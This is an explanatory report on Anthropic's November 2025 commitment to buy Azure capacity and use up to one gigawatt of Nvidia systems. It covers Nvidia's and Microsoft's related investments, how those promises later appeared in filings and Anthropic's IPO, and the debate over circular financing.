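# Anthropic's commitment to buy up to one gigawatt of Nvidia computing capacity, and the Nvidia and Microsoft investments announced with it

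## What the three companies announced in November 2025

On 18 November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic, the chip designer Nvidia and Microsoft announced linked agreements. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft and use up to one gigawatt of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, sells access to a family of AI models called Claude. It had more than 300,000 business customers by the time of the deal, and investors had recently valued it at $183 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft, Nvidia to invest in Anthropic as Claude maker commits $30 billion* (2025). Microsoft was a major backer of OpenAI, Anthropic's best-known rival.

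Companies like Anthropic use computing capacity, or compute, to train models on large amounts of data and then to run the finished models each time a customer sends a request. Both jobs need specialised chips: GPUs from Nvidia, TPUs from Google or Trainium chips from Amazon. AI developers mostly rent these chips from cloud providers, which house them in data centres. Microsoft's cloud service is Azure. Since electricity limits how many chips a site can run, the industry measures its largest projects by power. A gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the demand of 830,000 American homes.

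### Where Anthropic's compute came from

In October 2025 Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider" and described their joint Project Rainier, a cluster with hundreds of thousands of AI chips in several US data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the largest of Amazon's campuses to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips, which would make it the world's biggest cluster of non-Nvidia AI chips.

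Google had supplied Anthropic since 2023. On 23 October 2025, less than four weeks before the Nvidia deal, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would get access to up to one million TPUs. The expansion was worth tens of billions of dollars, and the companies expected it to bring well over a gigawatt online in 2026. The commitment to buy up to one gigawatt of Nvidia capacity was a large addition to Anthropic's plans, but no larger than the Google expansion.

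Companies sign deals like these years before they need the capacity because data centres are slow to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said building and reserving one takes one to two years, Fortune (2026) reported. An AI developer therefore has to order based on a forecast of its own revenue, and Anthropic's had been growing about tenfold a year. Amodei said that if he extrapolated that growth and bought $1 trillion of compute a year, but revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. A developer that orders too little may find no spare capacity to rent when customers arrive. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held the day after the announcement, that "the clouds are sold out". Amodei called the choice a "real dilemma" at a New York Times event that December, according to Bloomberg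 Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). A contract with a maximum and a low minimum eases the problem for the buyer, which is one reason it matters which of the November promises had minimums.

### The promises, one by one

The three companies posted almost identical texts on their websites at the same time. The version that Anthropic (2025) published contains these undertakings:

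| Who promised | What | Wording | Firm or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to Microsoft | Buy $30 billion of Azure capacity | "has committed to purchase" | Firm sum, no period given |
| Anthropic, supplier not named | Contract more capacity | "additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt" | Ceiling |
| Anthropic, supplier not named | Use Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, two successive generations of Nvidia hardware | "will initially be up to one gigawatt" | Ceiling, with more implied later |
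| Nvidia, to Anthropic | Invest up to $10 billion | "committing to invest up to" | Ceiling |
| Microsoft, to Anthropic | Invest up to $5 billion | "committing to invest up to" | Ceiling |
| Microsoft, to Anthropic | Keep Claude in its Copilot assistants | "committed to continuing access" | Firm, no period given |
| Microsoft and Anthropic, to Azure customers | Offer Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications | "will be able to access" | Firm, no volume given |

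The $30 billion is the only sum in the list not preceded by "up to". Taken literally, that wording set no minimum for Nvidia's investment. The companies also did not disclose the price per share or the closing date of the investments. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic* (2025) cited an unnamed person who said the money would form part of Anthropic's next funding round, so it depended on a transaction that had not yet happened. THE Journal's *AI Giants Form Partnership with Multibillion-Dollar Investments and Massive Azure Compute Deal* pointed out that the companies gave no timetable for the full gigawatt.

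The deal would also give Microsoft Foundry customers access to three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5). Claude would become the only leading model on sale through all three of the largest clouds, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Microsoft was already using Claude in GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, and in other Copilot products. "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a video released with the announcement. The companies published a figure for Anthropic's spending with Microsoft but not for what Microsoft would pay for Claude.

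Anthropic's version of the announcement ends with a sentence that isn't in Microsoft's or Nvidia's: "Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner." Anthropic evidently wanted to reassure Amazon, its largest supplier, on the day it made a deal with a competitor.

### Fitting Claude to Nvidia's chips, and the chips to Claude

As part of the deal, Nvidia and Anthropic said they would tune Anthropic's models for the best performance, efficiency and total cost of ownership on Nvidia hardware, and would tune future Nvidia designs for Anthropic's workloads. Total cost of ownership is everything a system costs over its life, including the purchase price, electricity and upkeep.

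A mixture-of-experts model, a common type of large model, contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each fragment of text to only a few of them. The full set of experts can be too big for one chip, so engineers spread them over many GPUs, and data must then travel between chips at layer after layer of the model. Nvidia's previous generation joined eight GPUs through NVLink, its fastest links, while a Grace Blackwell rack joins 72. To tune a model for the rack, engineers decide which expert sits on which GPU, how many requests to process together, and how to keep the chips calculating while data is in transit. Nvidia reported that the rack ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, with ten times the performance per watt of its older H200 chips and at a tenth of the cost per unit of text. None of the three companies said whether Claude is built this way, so these results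 show what is possible but are not a forecast for Claude.

The kind of work a chip will do can also shape its design. A model answers a request by first reading the whole prompt (prefill) and then writing the answer piece by piece (decode). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Microsoft to invest up to $15B in Anthropic* (2025) explained that Nvidia had already designed a separate GPU, the Rubin CPX, for prefill. A customer whose programming tool reads long code files before writing anything therefore has an interest in how much of a future system Nvidia devotes to prefill.

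Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the video that he was "really, really hoping" for a tenfold speed-up of Claude on Grace Blackwell, according to a rough machine transcript attached to Nadella's post. *Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic Forge 'Dream Come True' AI Alliance* (Ticong, 2025) instead reports that Huang "expects" the speed-up.

Supporting another platform has drawbacks too. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had degraded Claude's answers over the summer. One came from the compiler that translates programs into instructions for Google's TPU chips. The compiler mishandled the step in which the model picks out its most probable next words, and the fault affected one Claude model for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic wrote in the same account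 that each hardware platform "requires specific optimizations".

That account also undercuts Nvidia's claim, in its quarterly results on 19 November, that "for the first time, Anthropic will run and scale on NVIDIA infrastructure" (Nvidia, 2025). Huang and Kress also made this claim on the earnings call. But Anthropic had listed Nvidia GPUs among the platforms that served Claude on 17 September, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog that day. Its October statement on the Google expansion also described a strategy built on "three chip platforms", one of which was Nvidia's GPUs.

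So the claim is wrong as Nvidia worded it. The joint announcement made a narrower claim, describing only the "deep technology partnership" as a first. In the video, Amodei likewise spoke of adding "substantial use" of Nvidia's chips. The November agreement changed the scale of Anthropic's use and its direct working relationship with Nvidia. Anthropic had not disclosed how much of Claude already ran on Nvidia GPUs.

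### One gigawatt or two

The announcement mentions a gigawatt twice. In the paragraph on Azure, Anthropic commits to buy the $30 billion of capacity "and to contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt". In the paragraph on Nvidia, Anthropic's compute commitment "will initially be up to one gigawatt" on Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. The companies did not explain how the two sentences relate, and reporters interpreted them in at least three ways.

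Several news reports treated the statements as describing a single gigawatt, rented from Microsoft and running on Nvidia systems. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft would provide the capacity on the two generations of Nvidia systems. THE Journal described the gigawatt as an addition to the $30 billion, and Ticong did the same but called it an option.

Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) counted two separate blocks of capacity, up to one gigawatt on Azure and "a similar amount" on Nvidia's latest chips. The announcement's wording allows this reading because the paragraph on Nvidia names no cloud provider. AI developers use Nvidia's systems through many cloud providers. OpenAI, for example, was using them through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

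Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* (2025), by contrast, included the gigawatt in the $30 billion. The word "additional" counts against that reading, unless it means in addition to what Anthropic already rented from Amazon and Google, which the grammar barely permits.

The wording best fits a single gigawatt in addition to the $30 billion. The announcement opens by describing Claude as scaling on Azure "powered by NVIDIA", which ties the two suppliers to the same machines. Amodei also gave only one capacity figure in the video, while talking about Nvidia, and added "that's just where we're starting". This evidence is fairly weak, and it doesn't rule out Nvidia capacity in other clouds.

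Within a day, Nvidia was using firmer wording. In its results release, it described Anthropic as "initially adopting 1 gigawatt", without the words "up to", though Kress still said "up to 1 gigawatt" on the earnings call. Ticong understates the commitment by calling it an "option", since Anthropic had at least committed to contract for some capacity.

### What one gigawatt buys

A data sheet from the server maker Supermicro gives the operating power of a Grace Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs as 125 to 135 kilowatts. Cooling and power conversion take more electricity on top. Epoch AI, a research group, allows 14% for this in its model of a one-gigawatt data centre. If the gigawatt covers the whole site, the sum runs as follows:

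- 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.14 ≈ 877,000 kW for the computers
- 877,000 kW ÷ 130 kW per rack ≈ 6,750 racks
- 6,750 racks × 72 ≈ 486,000 GPUs

The estimate depends on how much power each rack draws and what the gigawatt covers. Lockwood, in technical notes on the same rack, gives about 120 kilowatts, which raises the total to about 526,000 GPUs. If the gigawatt covers only the computers, as in Epoch AI's model, 130-kilowatt racks would hold about 554,000. Half a million is a reasonable round number for Grace Blackwell. Vera Rubin racks draw much more power, so a gigawatt would support fewer of them. The manufacturer Foxconn expects at most 3,557 racks per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

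Estimates in 2025 of the cost of a gigawatt of capacity differed by more than a factor of two. In August, in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang put it at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia would collect about $35 billion. In November he said Nvidia's share was roughly $30 billion for Grace Blackwell and would be higher for Rubin. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion for the entire site, or $5.9 million a rack, with GPUs making up 39% of the cost, as reported in Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein's analyst thought Nvidia was already pricing in later, more expensive generations. That can't fully explain the gap, because Huang's $30 billion for Grace Blackwell alone is 86% of Bernstein's total. Industry executives cited by Khaleej Times gave a still lower estimate of $20 billion to $25 billion.

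Anthropic's $30 billion would pay for most of a one-gigawatt site on Bernstein's estimate and about half of one on Nvidia's. But Anthropic was renting, so it would pay by the year. Epoch AI estimates the owner's annual cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion per gigawatt. The chip analyst Dylan Patel uses a rental price of roughly $10 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, $30 billion would rent one gigawatt for three years or half a gigawatt for six.

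The $30 billion was therefore about enough to pay for the gigawatt itself, which is what Asianet Newsable assumed it was for. If the gigawatt came on top of the $30 billion, as the wording suggests, Anthropic would pay about $10 billion more for each year it used the full gigawatt, and could end up spending far more than the announced sum. The minimum commitment to Microsoft later came to $44.9 billion.

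## How the promises became investments and contracts, November 2025 to November 2026

In the year after the announcement, the three companies turned many of their promises into signed agreements. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft became public in some detail, but Nvidia's own filings never showed how much it had invested in Anthropic.

### Nvidia's agreement to invest

In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the same month as the announcement, Nvidia disclosed that it had entered into an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, "subject to certain closing conditions". Nvidia didn't list the conditions.

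This was firmer than Nvidia's arrangement with OpenAI at the time, which Nvidia described in the same passage as a letter of intent "with an opportunity to invest". A letter of intent usually means that the parties still have to agree on a contract.

The sum was large compared with Nvidia's investments in private companies, but not compared with its cash and marketable securities. At the end of October 2025, Nvidia valued all its stakes in private companies at $8.2 billion, less than the maximum it might invest in Anthropic. It held $60.6 billion in cash and marketable securities. Nvidia also reported $6.5 billion in outstanding investment commitments as of 26 October, which did not include the later Anthropic commitment.

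### How much Nvidia and Microsoft paid

In February 2026 Anthropic announced its Series G, a $30 billion private funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. The round reportedly included "a portion" of the money Nvidia and Microsoft had promised. At that valuation, Nvidia's full $10 billion would have bought about 2.6% of Anthropic and Microsoft's full $5 billion about 1.3%, so those are upper limits on what each bought in the February round. Anthropic sold more shares in another round in May and June, which would have diluted both holdings unless the two companies bought more.

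Nvidia's accounts don't settle how much it paid. They show its stakes in private companies as a single total, which grew quickly after the deal:

| Quarter ending | Added during the quarter | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | $3.7 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 25 January 2026 | $12.8 billion | $22.3 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | $17.9 billion | $42.3 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $13.1 billion | $47.9 billion |

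The January addition is the cash Nvidia spent on such stakes, and the other additions are what it calls net additions. The totals also rise when a new funding round raises a company's value. They fall when a company goes public and Nvidia moves the stake to another line, as it did with $12.3 billion of holdings in the July quarter.

Nvidia therefore put about $44 billion into private companies in the nine months after October 2025. That total could include the full $10 billion for Anthropic or a much smaller amount. The additions were largest in the quarter of Anthropic's Series G, which may reflect an investment in Anthropic, but Nvidia was investing in other companies too.

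Nvidia may also not yet have paid some of the money it committed to Anthropic. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the April quarter reports $27 billion of investments that the company had committed to but not yet made. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the July quarter reports $25 billion and describes the recipients as "AI model makers, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". Both reports describe these commitments as subject to "certain contingencies", much as Nvidia's commitment to Anthropic had been.

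### Who disclosed the relationship

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 SEC filings of its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts. The newsletter counted eighteen relationships, only four of which were named in both parties' filings. The relationship with Nvidia was one of eight that only Anthropic named. According to the newsletter, Nvidia had named Anthropic only once, in its November 2025 10-Q.

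The results that Nvidia (2026) released on 25 February listed "an investment and deep technology partnership with Anthropic" among the highlights. Nvidia (2026) also issued a version signed by Kress, apparently as part of a Form 8-K, which companies use to report news to the SEC between quarterly reports.

The difference probably comes from what counts as a filing. Companies usually "furnish" their results releases to the SEC, which exposes them to less legal liability than "filing" them. Cape Fear Advisors seems to leave out furnished documents, since it says the filings of CoreWeave, a cloud company, don't mention Anthropic, even though CoreWeave's furnished releases do. By that definition, the newsletter's count may well be right, but Nvidia did acknowledge the investment after November 2025.

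Nvidia did not disclose the size of the stake in its February release. The release listed events from the quarter that had just ended, so the line about the investment probably refers to the original announcement.

Cape Fear Advisors found that Microsoft didn't name Anthropic in its 2026 filings, and suggested that companies tend to name a customer when the contract is large relative to their revenue. It put Anthropic's yearly commitment at about 2.1% of Microsoft's revenue. Amazon doesn't fit this pattern, because it names Anthropic even though Anthropic's commitment is only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue.

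Anthropic's share structure also makes it hard to see what its suppliers own. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares, Class N, held primarily by "strategic business partners". A Class N share has the same economic rights as an ordinary share and generally converts into one if the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. As Cape Fear Advisors pointed out, the parts of a prospectus that list major shareholders and related parties are based on voting shares, so a supplier can own many Class N shares without appearing there. Nvidia and Microsoft fit the description of Class N holders. If they do hold Class N shares, their investments gave them a share of Anthropic's value and almost no say in shareholder votes.

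### The Azure contract

Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its share offering, became public in October 2026 and included the terms of the agreement with Microsoft. Two newsletter articles summarised those terms. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) used the first public version of the filing, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) used an amended version from 2 November.

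Both report that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Sean, the companies signed the agreement in November 2025, and the minimum applies from November 2026 to June 2033. Zinner gives the end as May 2033. Anthropic may have changed the date between versions, as it did with its minimum for Google, which rose from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The extra month hardly matters to the yearly cost:

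- November 2026 to June 2033 is 80 months
- $44.9 billion ÷ 80 ≈ $561 million a month, or about $6.7 billion a year
- With an end in May, the average is about $6.8 billion a year

The payments may not be even, so these are averages and not a schedule.

The minimum is $14.9 billion, or about 50%, higher than the $30 billion in the announcement. Neither writer explains the increase. The extra amount may cover part of the additional capacity that Anthropic had said it would contract. The companies may instead have agreed on a longer term or different prices after the announcement, or the announced sum may have been a rounded, cautious figure for what they had already signed.

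If the extra $14.9 billion is for additional capacity, it would pay for only about 0.2 gigawatts over the whole term, at the rental price of roughly $10 billion per gigawatt per year used earlier. The full $44.9 billion would pay for about two-thirds of a gigawatt. So the binding minimum is probably too small to keep a full gigawatt running until 2033, and far too small to add a gigawatt to what the original $30 billion buys. Anthropic can spend more than the minimum, and at lower prices the same money would rent more capacity.

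Anthropic has two ways out of the contract. It can end the whole agreement if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it can cancel individual tranches (blocks of capacity) that Microsoft doesn't deliver. A fall in demand for Claude is not a ground for cancelling, so Anthropic would still owe the minimum.

The two accounts differ slightly on the second exit. Zinner writes of capacity that was "never delivered", while Sean writes of capacity that Microsoft "has not delivered". Zinner's wording might exclude a tranche that is late. Neither writer says how long Anthropic has to wait before it may cancel, or how much a cancelled tranche would reduce the $44.9 billion.

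The compute commitment is much more binding than the announcement suggested. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted such commitments with Anthropic's income from customers, who can leave at any time. If demand slowed, Anthropic's margins would shrink because it would still owe the compute bills.

Anthropic's finances had improved by the time the minimum took effect. Zinner reports that it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but a year later these costs were 55% of revenue. According to Sean, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that pace, a year of the Microsoft minimum would take about 10% of annual revenue. Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly three times the total minimum over the life of the contract. But Microsoft's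 contract was only about 5% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had committed to all its suppliers, of which $69.8 billion was due within twelve months.

### Whether the capacity has arrived

The minimum period began a year after the companies signed, which fits Amodei's estimate of how long data centres take to build. The timing suggests that Microsoft planned to have some capacity ready by November 2026, but it doesn't prove that the machines were running by then.

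The chips were becoming available. In February 2026 Nvidia said Azure would be among the first clouds to offer Vera Rubin systems, along with those of Amazon, Google and Oracle. On 17 November Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs "has shipped". Nvidia didn't name the customers who had received it in the headline. A rack needs power, cooling and network connections before a cloud provider can rent it out, so customers can't use it until some time after it ships.

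In late October, Sean reports, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Sean does not link the late capacity to Anthropic. But if Microsoft was counting on it for one of Anthropic's tranches, the delay might eventually give Anthropic a right to cancel, depending on which description of the exit terms is accurate.

Nvidia's statement in February that Anthropic "is scaling its Claude model on Microsoft Azure" is weak evidence that the work was already under way, because the three companies had used almost the same words on the day they announced the deal. Some of Claude may have been running on Nvidia chips in Azure by December 2026, but none of these statements gives an amount. Evidence of Claude running on Nvidia hardware wouldn't by itself show that it was running in Azure, because Anthropic had also agreed to rent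 Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI.

There is even less evidence of results from the joint engineering. Huang had hoped for a tenfold speed-up of Claude on Grace Blackwell. In its February release, Nvidia said that four companies that run AI models for customers had cut their costs by up to ten times on Blackwell chips, and that Rubin would cut the cost of producing text by up to ten times again. The four companies got their results with open-source models, and the Rubin figure compares two generations of hardware. Nvidia gave no result for Claude and mentioned no chip design changes that came from working with Anthropic.

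A year after the announcement, outsiders could not tell from these releases whether the engineering work had achieved what Huang hoped for. The work may still have been valuable. Anthropic has little reason to publish how efficiently Claude runs, since competitors could use this to estimate its costs, and any influence on a future chip would take years to appear in a product.

### The Nasdaq listing

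In the version of the S-1 dated 17 November 2026, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic would sell about 801 million of them, and existing shareholders would sell the rest. The banks handling the sale could buy up to 123.75 million more from Anthropic if demand was high enough.

Nvidia had reportedly considered buying shares in the offering. Its last reported quarter ended on 25 October, so any purchase would appear in its accounts for the quarter ending in January 2027, and Nvidia might not name Anthropic even there. The listing makes Nvidia's existing stake easier to value because Anthropic's shares now have a market price.

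Anthropic listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share on 19 November, a year and a day after the announcement with Nvidia and Microsoft. The price was $5 above the top of the range. If the number of shares stayed the same, Anthropic raised about $66.5 billion before fees, more than four times the maximum that Nvidia and Microsoft had promised to invest.

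## The circular-financing criticism and the replies

Critics criticized the deal as circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, directly or through others. The supplier's sales rise, but some of the money may be its own. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that the circular nature of such investments had "raised eyebrows", and Capital Brief linked the deal to investors' growing concern about them. Two days later, the reporter Sharon Goldman (2025), in *The 'loopification' of AI is making me dizzy*, traced the circle from one company to the next and asked what would happen if one of them stumbled.

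Critics of circular deals have made at least three complaints. One is that a supplier's investment in its customers makes demand look bigger than it is. Another is that the supplier loses twice in a downturn, on its sales and on its shares in those customers. Some also argue that companies with linked interests push up each other's valuations without an independent test.

### Where the money goes

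The payments in the deal run as follows:

- Nvidia and Microsoft pay Anthropic up to $15 billion for shares.
- Anthropic pays Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for Azure capacity.
- Microsoft buys Nvidia systems to provide the capacity, or rents them from a company that has bought them.
- Microsoft pays Anthropic for the Claude models in its Copilot products.

Rijo's (2026) breakdown of Anthropic's S-1, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, classes Nvidia as an indirect supplier because Anthropic gets Nvidia's GPUs through cloud companies. This arrangement affects who bears the risk, because a cloud company has to pay for its machines early, while Anthropic pays rent over more than six years. If Anthropic stopped paying, Microsoft would lose the rent, but Nvidia would already have been paid for the chips.

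The full $15 billion would be half of the $30 billion in the announcement and a third of the $44.9 billion minimum, so even if Anthropic spent all of it on Azure, the other two-thirds of the minimum would have to come from elsewhere. That limits how much of the spending the two investors can have funded, but it doesn't show which dollars paid for what. If Anthropic pays salaries with Nvidia's money, it has more of its customers' money left for Microsoft. The limit also doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without the investment. It might have raised the money elsewhere and signed the same contract, or signed a smaller one.

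Nvidia's investment is larger than Microsoft's relative to the revenue each would receive, because only part of Anthropic's rent goes towards Nvidia hardware. Microsoft's $5 billion is 11% of the minimum it will collect. By Huang's estimates, Nvidia would collect $20 billion to $23 billion for the two-thirds of a gigawatt that the minimum would pay for, so its $10 billion investment could equal almost half of those sales.

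Another loop appeared when Anthropic listed its shares. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *“AI界央行”英伟达，钱都流向哪了？* (2026), reported that Nvidia had committed to buy $10 billion of shares in the offering. In return, Anthropic had reportedly signed a $35 billion agreement to lease capacity from Lambda, a cloud company that Nvidia also backs. The share purchase may include some or all of the $10 billion promised in November 2025. If it was all new money, Nvidia and Microsoft could have invested up to $25 billion, or 31% of the Azure minimum and the Lambda agreement combined.

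### Whether supplier money inflates demand

Goldman worried that circular deals make it harder to tell whether there is real demand. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport, had raised the same doubt about Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI, asking how far Nvidia was "buying demand or subsidizing demand". Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley warned that such deals can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value, according to Quartz, which included the Anthropic deal among its examples. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused several AI companies, including Nvidia, of "suspicious revenue recognition" because of their investments in customers.

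Reuters' *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst* (2025) reported that Nvidia responded to Burry and others in a memo to stock analysts that month. *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* quotes the company as saying it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue" and reports its statement that customers pay within 53 days. Prompt payment is good evidence that Nvidia collects the money for the sales it reports, but it has little bearing on the Anthropic deal, where Nvidia's customer is Microsoft or another cloud company. Microsoft can pay on time regardless of where Anthropic gets its money.

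Anthropic's own customers are a better answer to the charge. The S-1 figures that Zinner and Sean reported show how much of its compute and infrastructure cost their payments covered:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | | | About 200% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | About $9.0 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

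In the first half of 2025, Anthropic needed investors' money to pay its suppliers. By the time the Azure minimum began, its revenue more than covered its compute costs. In the prospectus, Anthropic attributed the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance.

But the improvement hasn't been steady. Sean's growth rates imply that compute costs were about 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. They were 58% in the third, when compute costs rose 77% and revenue rose only 47%.

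In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $7 billion more from customers than it spent on compute, so it is not merely passing its investors' money on to its suppliers. But it could still have ordered too much capacity. Money from suppliers may have led it to order more than it otherwise would have, to order sooner, or to choose Nvidia's chips over Google's. Its commitments of $895.4 billion equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, although it can cancel some of them.

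Some of Anthropic's revenue also comes from its suppliers. Microsoft buys Claude for its own products, and PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's "largest revenue counterparties". Much of the revenue that comes through the cloud providers is probably from outside customers, since Rijo reports that Anthropic pays the providers fees on nearly half of its sales.

Revenue also has to cover more than compute. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook counted $126.8 billion of capital behind Anthropic, which had not yet produced any cumulative free cash flow (the cash left after a company pays for its operations and investments). Investors were still paying for part of Anthropic's growth. Nvidia and Microsoft's maximum investment of $15 billion is about 12% of the $126.8 billion, so most of the capital came from other investors.

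### Telecom loans and the OpenAI plan

Around 2000, makers of telecom equipment such as Lucent and Nortel lent young phone companies money to buy that equipment. They reported the sales before the customers had repaid the loans. When customers such as Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost the money it had lent and the orders it had expected. In its memo, Nvidia said it did not resemble Lucent, and pointed out that customers in typical vendor financing repay their supplier over years.

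The difference between lending to a customer and buying its shares matters in the Anthropic deal. A borrower has to repay on schedule even when business is bad, which can push it into bankruptcy. Anthropic doesn't have to repay money it received for shares, so Nvidia's investment is less likely to make it fail than a loan would be. But if Anthropic did go bankrupt, Nvidia would probably recover less than a lender would, because lenders are repaid before shareholders. Nvidia would also gain more than a lender if Anthropic did well.

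Anthropic still has something like a debt in this deal, but it owes it to Microsoft, in the form of the Azure minimum.

Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI, announced in September 2025, is a closer comparison. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion, and OpenAI would buy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity. That is $10 billion per gigawatt, the same as Nvidia's maximum for Anthropic if Anthropic used the full gigawatt. If Nvidia's sales are about $35 billion per gigawatt, Huang's figure, the investment would be about 29% of sales in both cases. But the OpenAI plan was ten times larger, and Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent.

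Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI in February 2026 as part of a $110 billion funding round, according to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026). So most of the round came from other investors.

Nvidia's memo was a less accurate description of the company a year later. By October 2026, Nvidia had given $118 billion of credit guarantees, under which it pays only if another party fails to. Of these, $105 billion supported a data-centre project in Ohio, which GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* describes as an OpenAI campus. Guarantees are not the same as loans, but they bring back the risk that hurt Lucent. Jim Chanos, a short seller who rejected Nvidia's defence in 2025, had already named the arrival of debt in the AI market as a further concern.

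The Federal Reserve described a similar pattern in its November 2026 report on financial stability. Makers of GPUs often guarantee the resale value of chips that a smaller company pledges as security for a loan. Chip designers and large cloud companies often buy shares in the borrower as well, which creates "circular financing", according to the summary by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. The Fed concluded that these companies could lose far more in a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

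The Fed also compared the data-centre boom with the telecom boom. Investment may soon grow faster than it did in the 1990s, but the large cloud companies have strong cash flows and, at least until 2026, needed less debt to pay for it. Microsoft is one of those companies, and its place between Nvidia and Anthropic makes this deal safer for Nvidia than Lucent's loans were for Lucent.

### Whether outsiders tested the valuation

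The investments from Nvidia and Microsoft implied that Anthropic was worth about $350 billion, up from $183 billion two months earlier, according to AllMind. Castagno's warning about inflated valuations seems to apply here, because two companies that expected to profit from Anthropic's spending had agreed to terms that almost doubled its value.

Investors that do not sell computing capacity to Anthropic soon paid a higher price for its shares. The Singaporean state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the February 2026 round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The round raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Even if Nvidia and Microsoft had invested their full $15 billion in it, half of the money would have come from other investors.

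In May Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia as the round's leaders. Large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of the money under earlier commitments, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested. These chip makers benefit from AI spending too, but most of the money probably came from investors who weren't suppliers.

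Public investors then bought shares in the November offering. If Nvidia did buy $10 billion of them, that was about 15% of what Anthropic raised.

The complaint was fair in November 2025, but later funding rounds resolved much of it, because the investors in those rounds had no compute sales to gain from overpaying. They weren't wholly independent, though. They knew that suppliers had promised Anthropic capital and capacity, which may have made them willing to pay more, and they could have been too optimistic about AI for the same reasons as the suppliers.

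A higher valuation can also raise an investor's reported profit before it sells any shares. Amazon, for example, recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, Rijo reports. But on the day the companies announced the November deal, Microsoft's shares fell 2.7% and Nvidia's fell 2.8%, while the wider market fell 0.8%.

### Losing twice in a downturn

In November 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quoted James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, who called Nvidia "double exposed" to a fall in AI spending. Nvidia would sell fewer chips while its shares in AI companies lost value. It spent the $58.1 billion in the nine months to 25 October, nearly twelve times as much as in the same period a year earlier and almost as much as it spent buying back its own shares.

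Part of this risk was visible that autumn. 财联社 reported that the eight listed companies in which Nvidia owned shares lost a combined $820 billion of market value after Nvidia's own shares peaked on 6 October, with SpaceX and Intel accounting for most of the fall. But Nvidia's revenue for the quarter still more than doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion.

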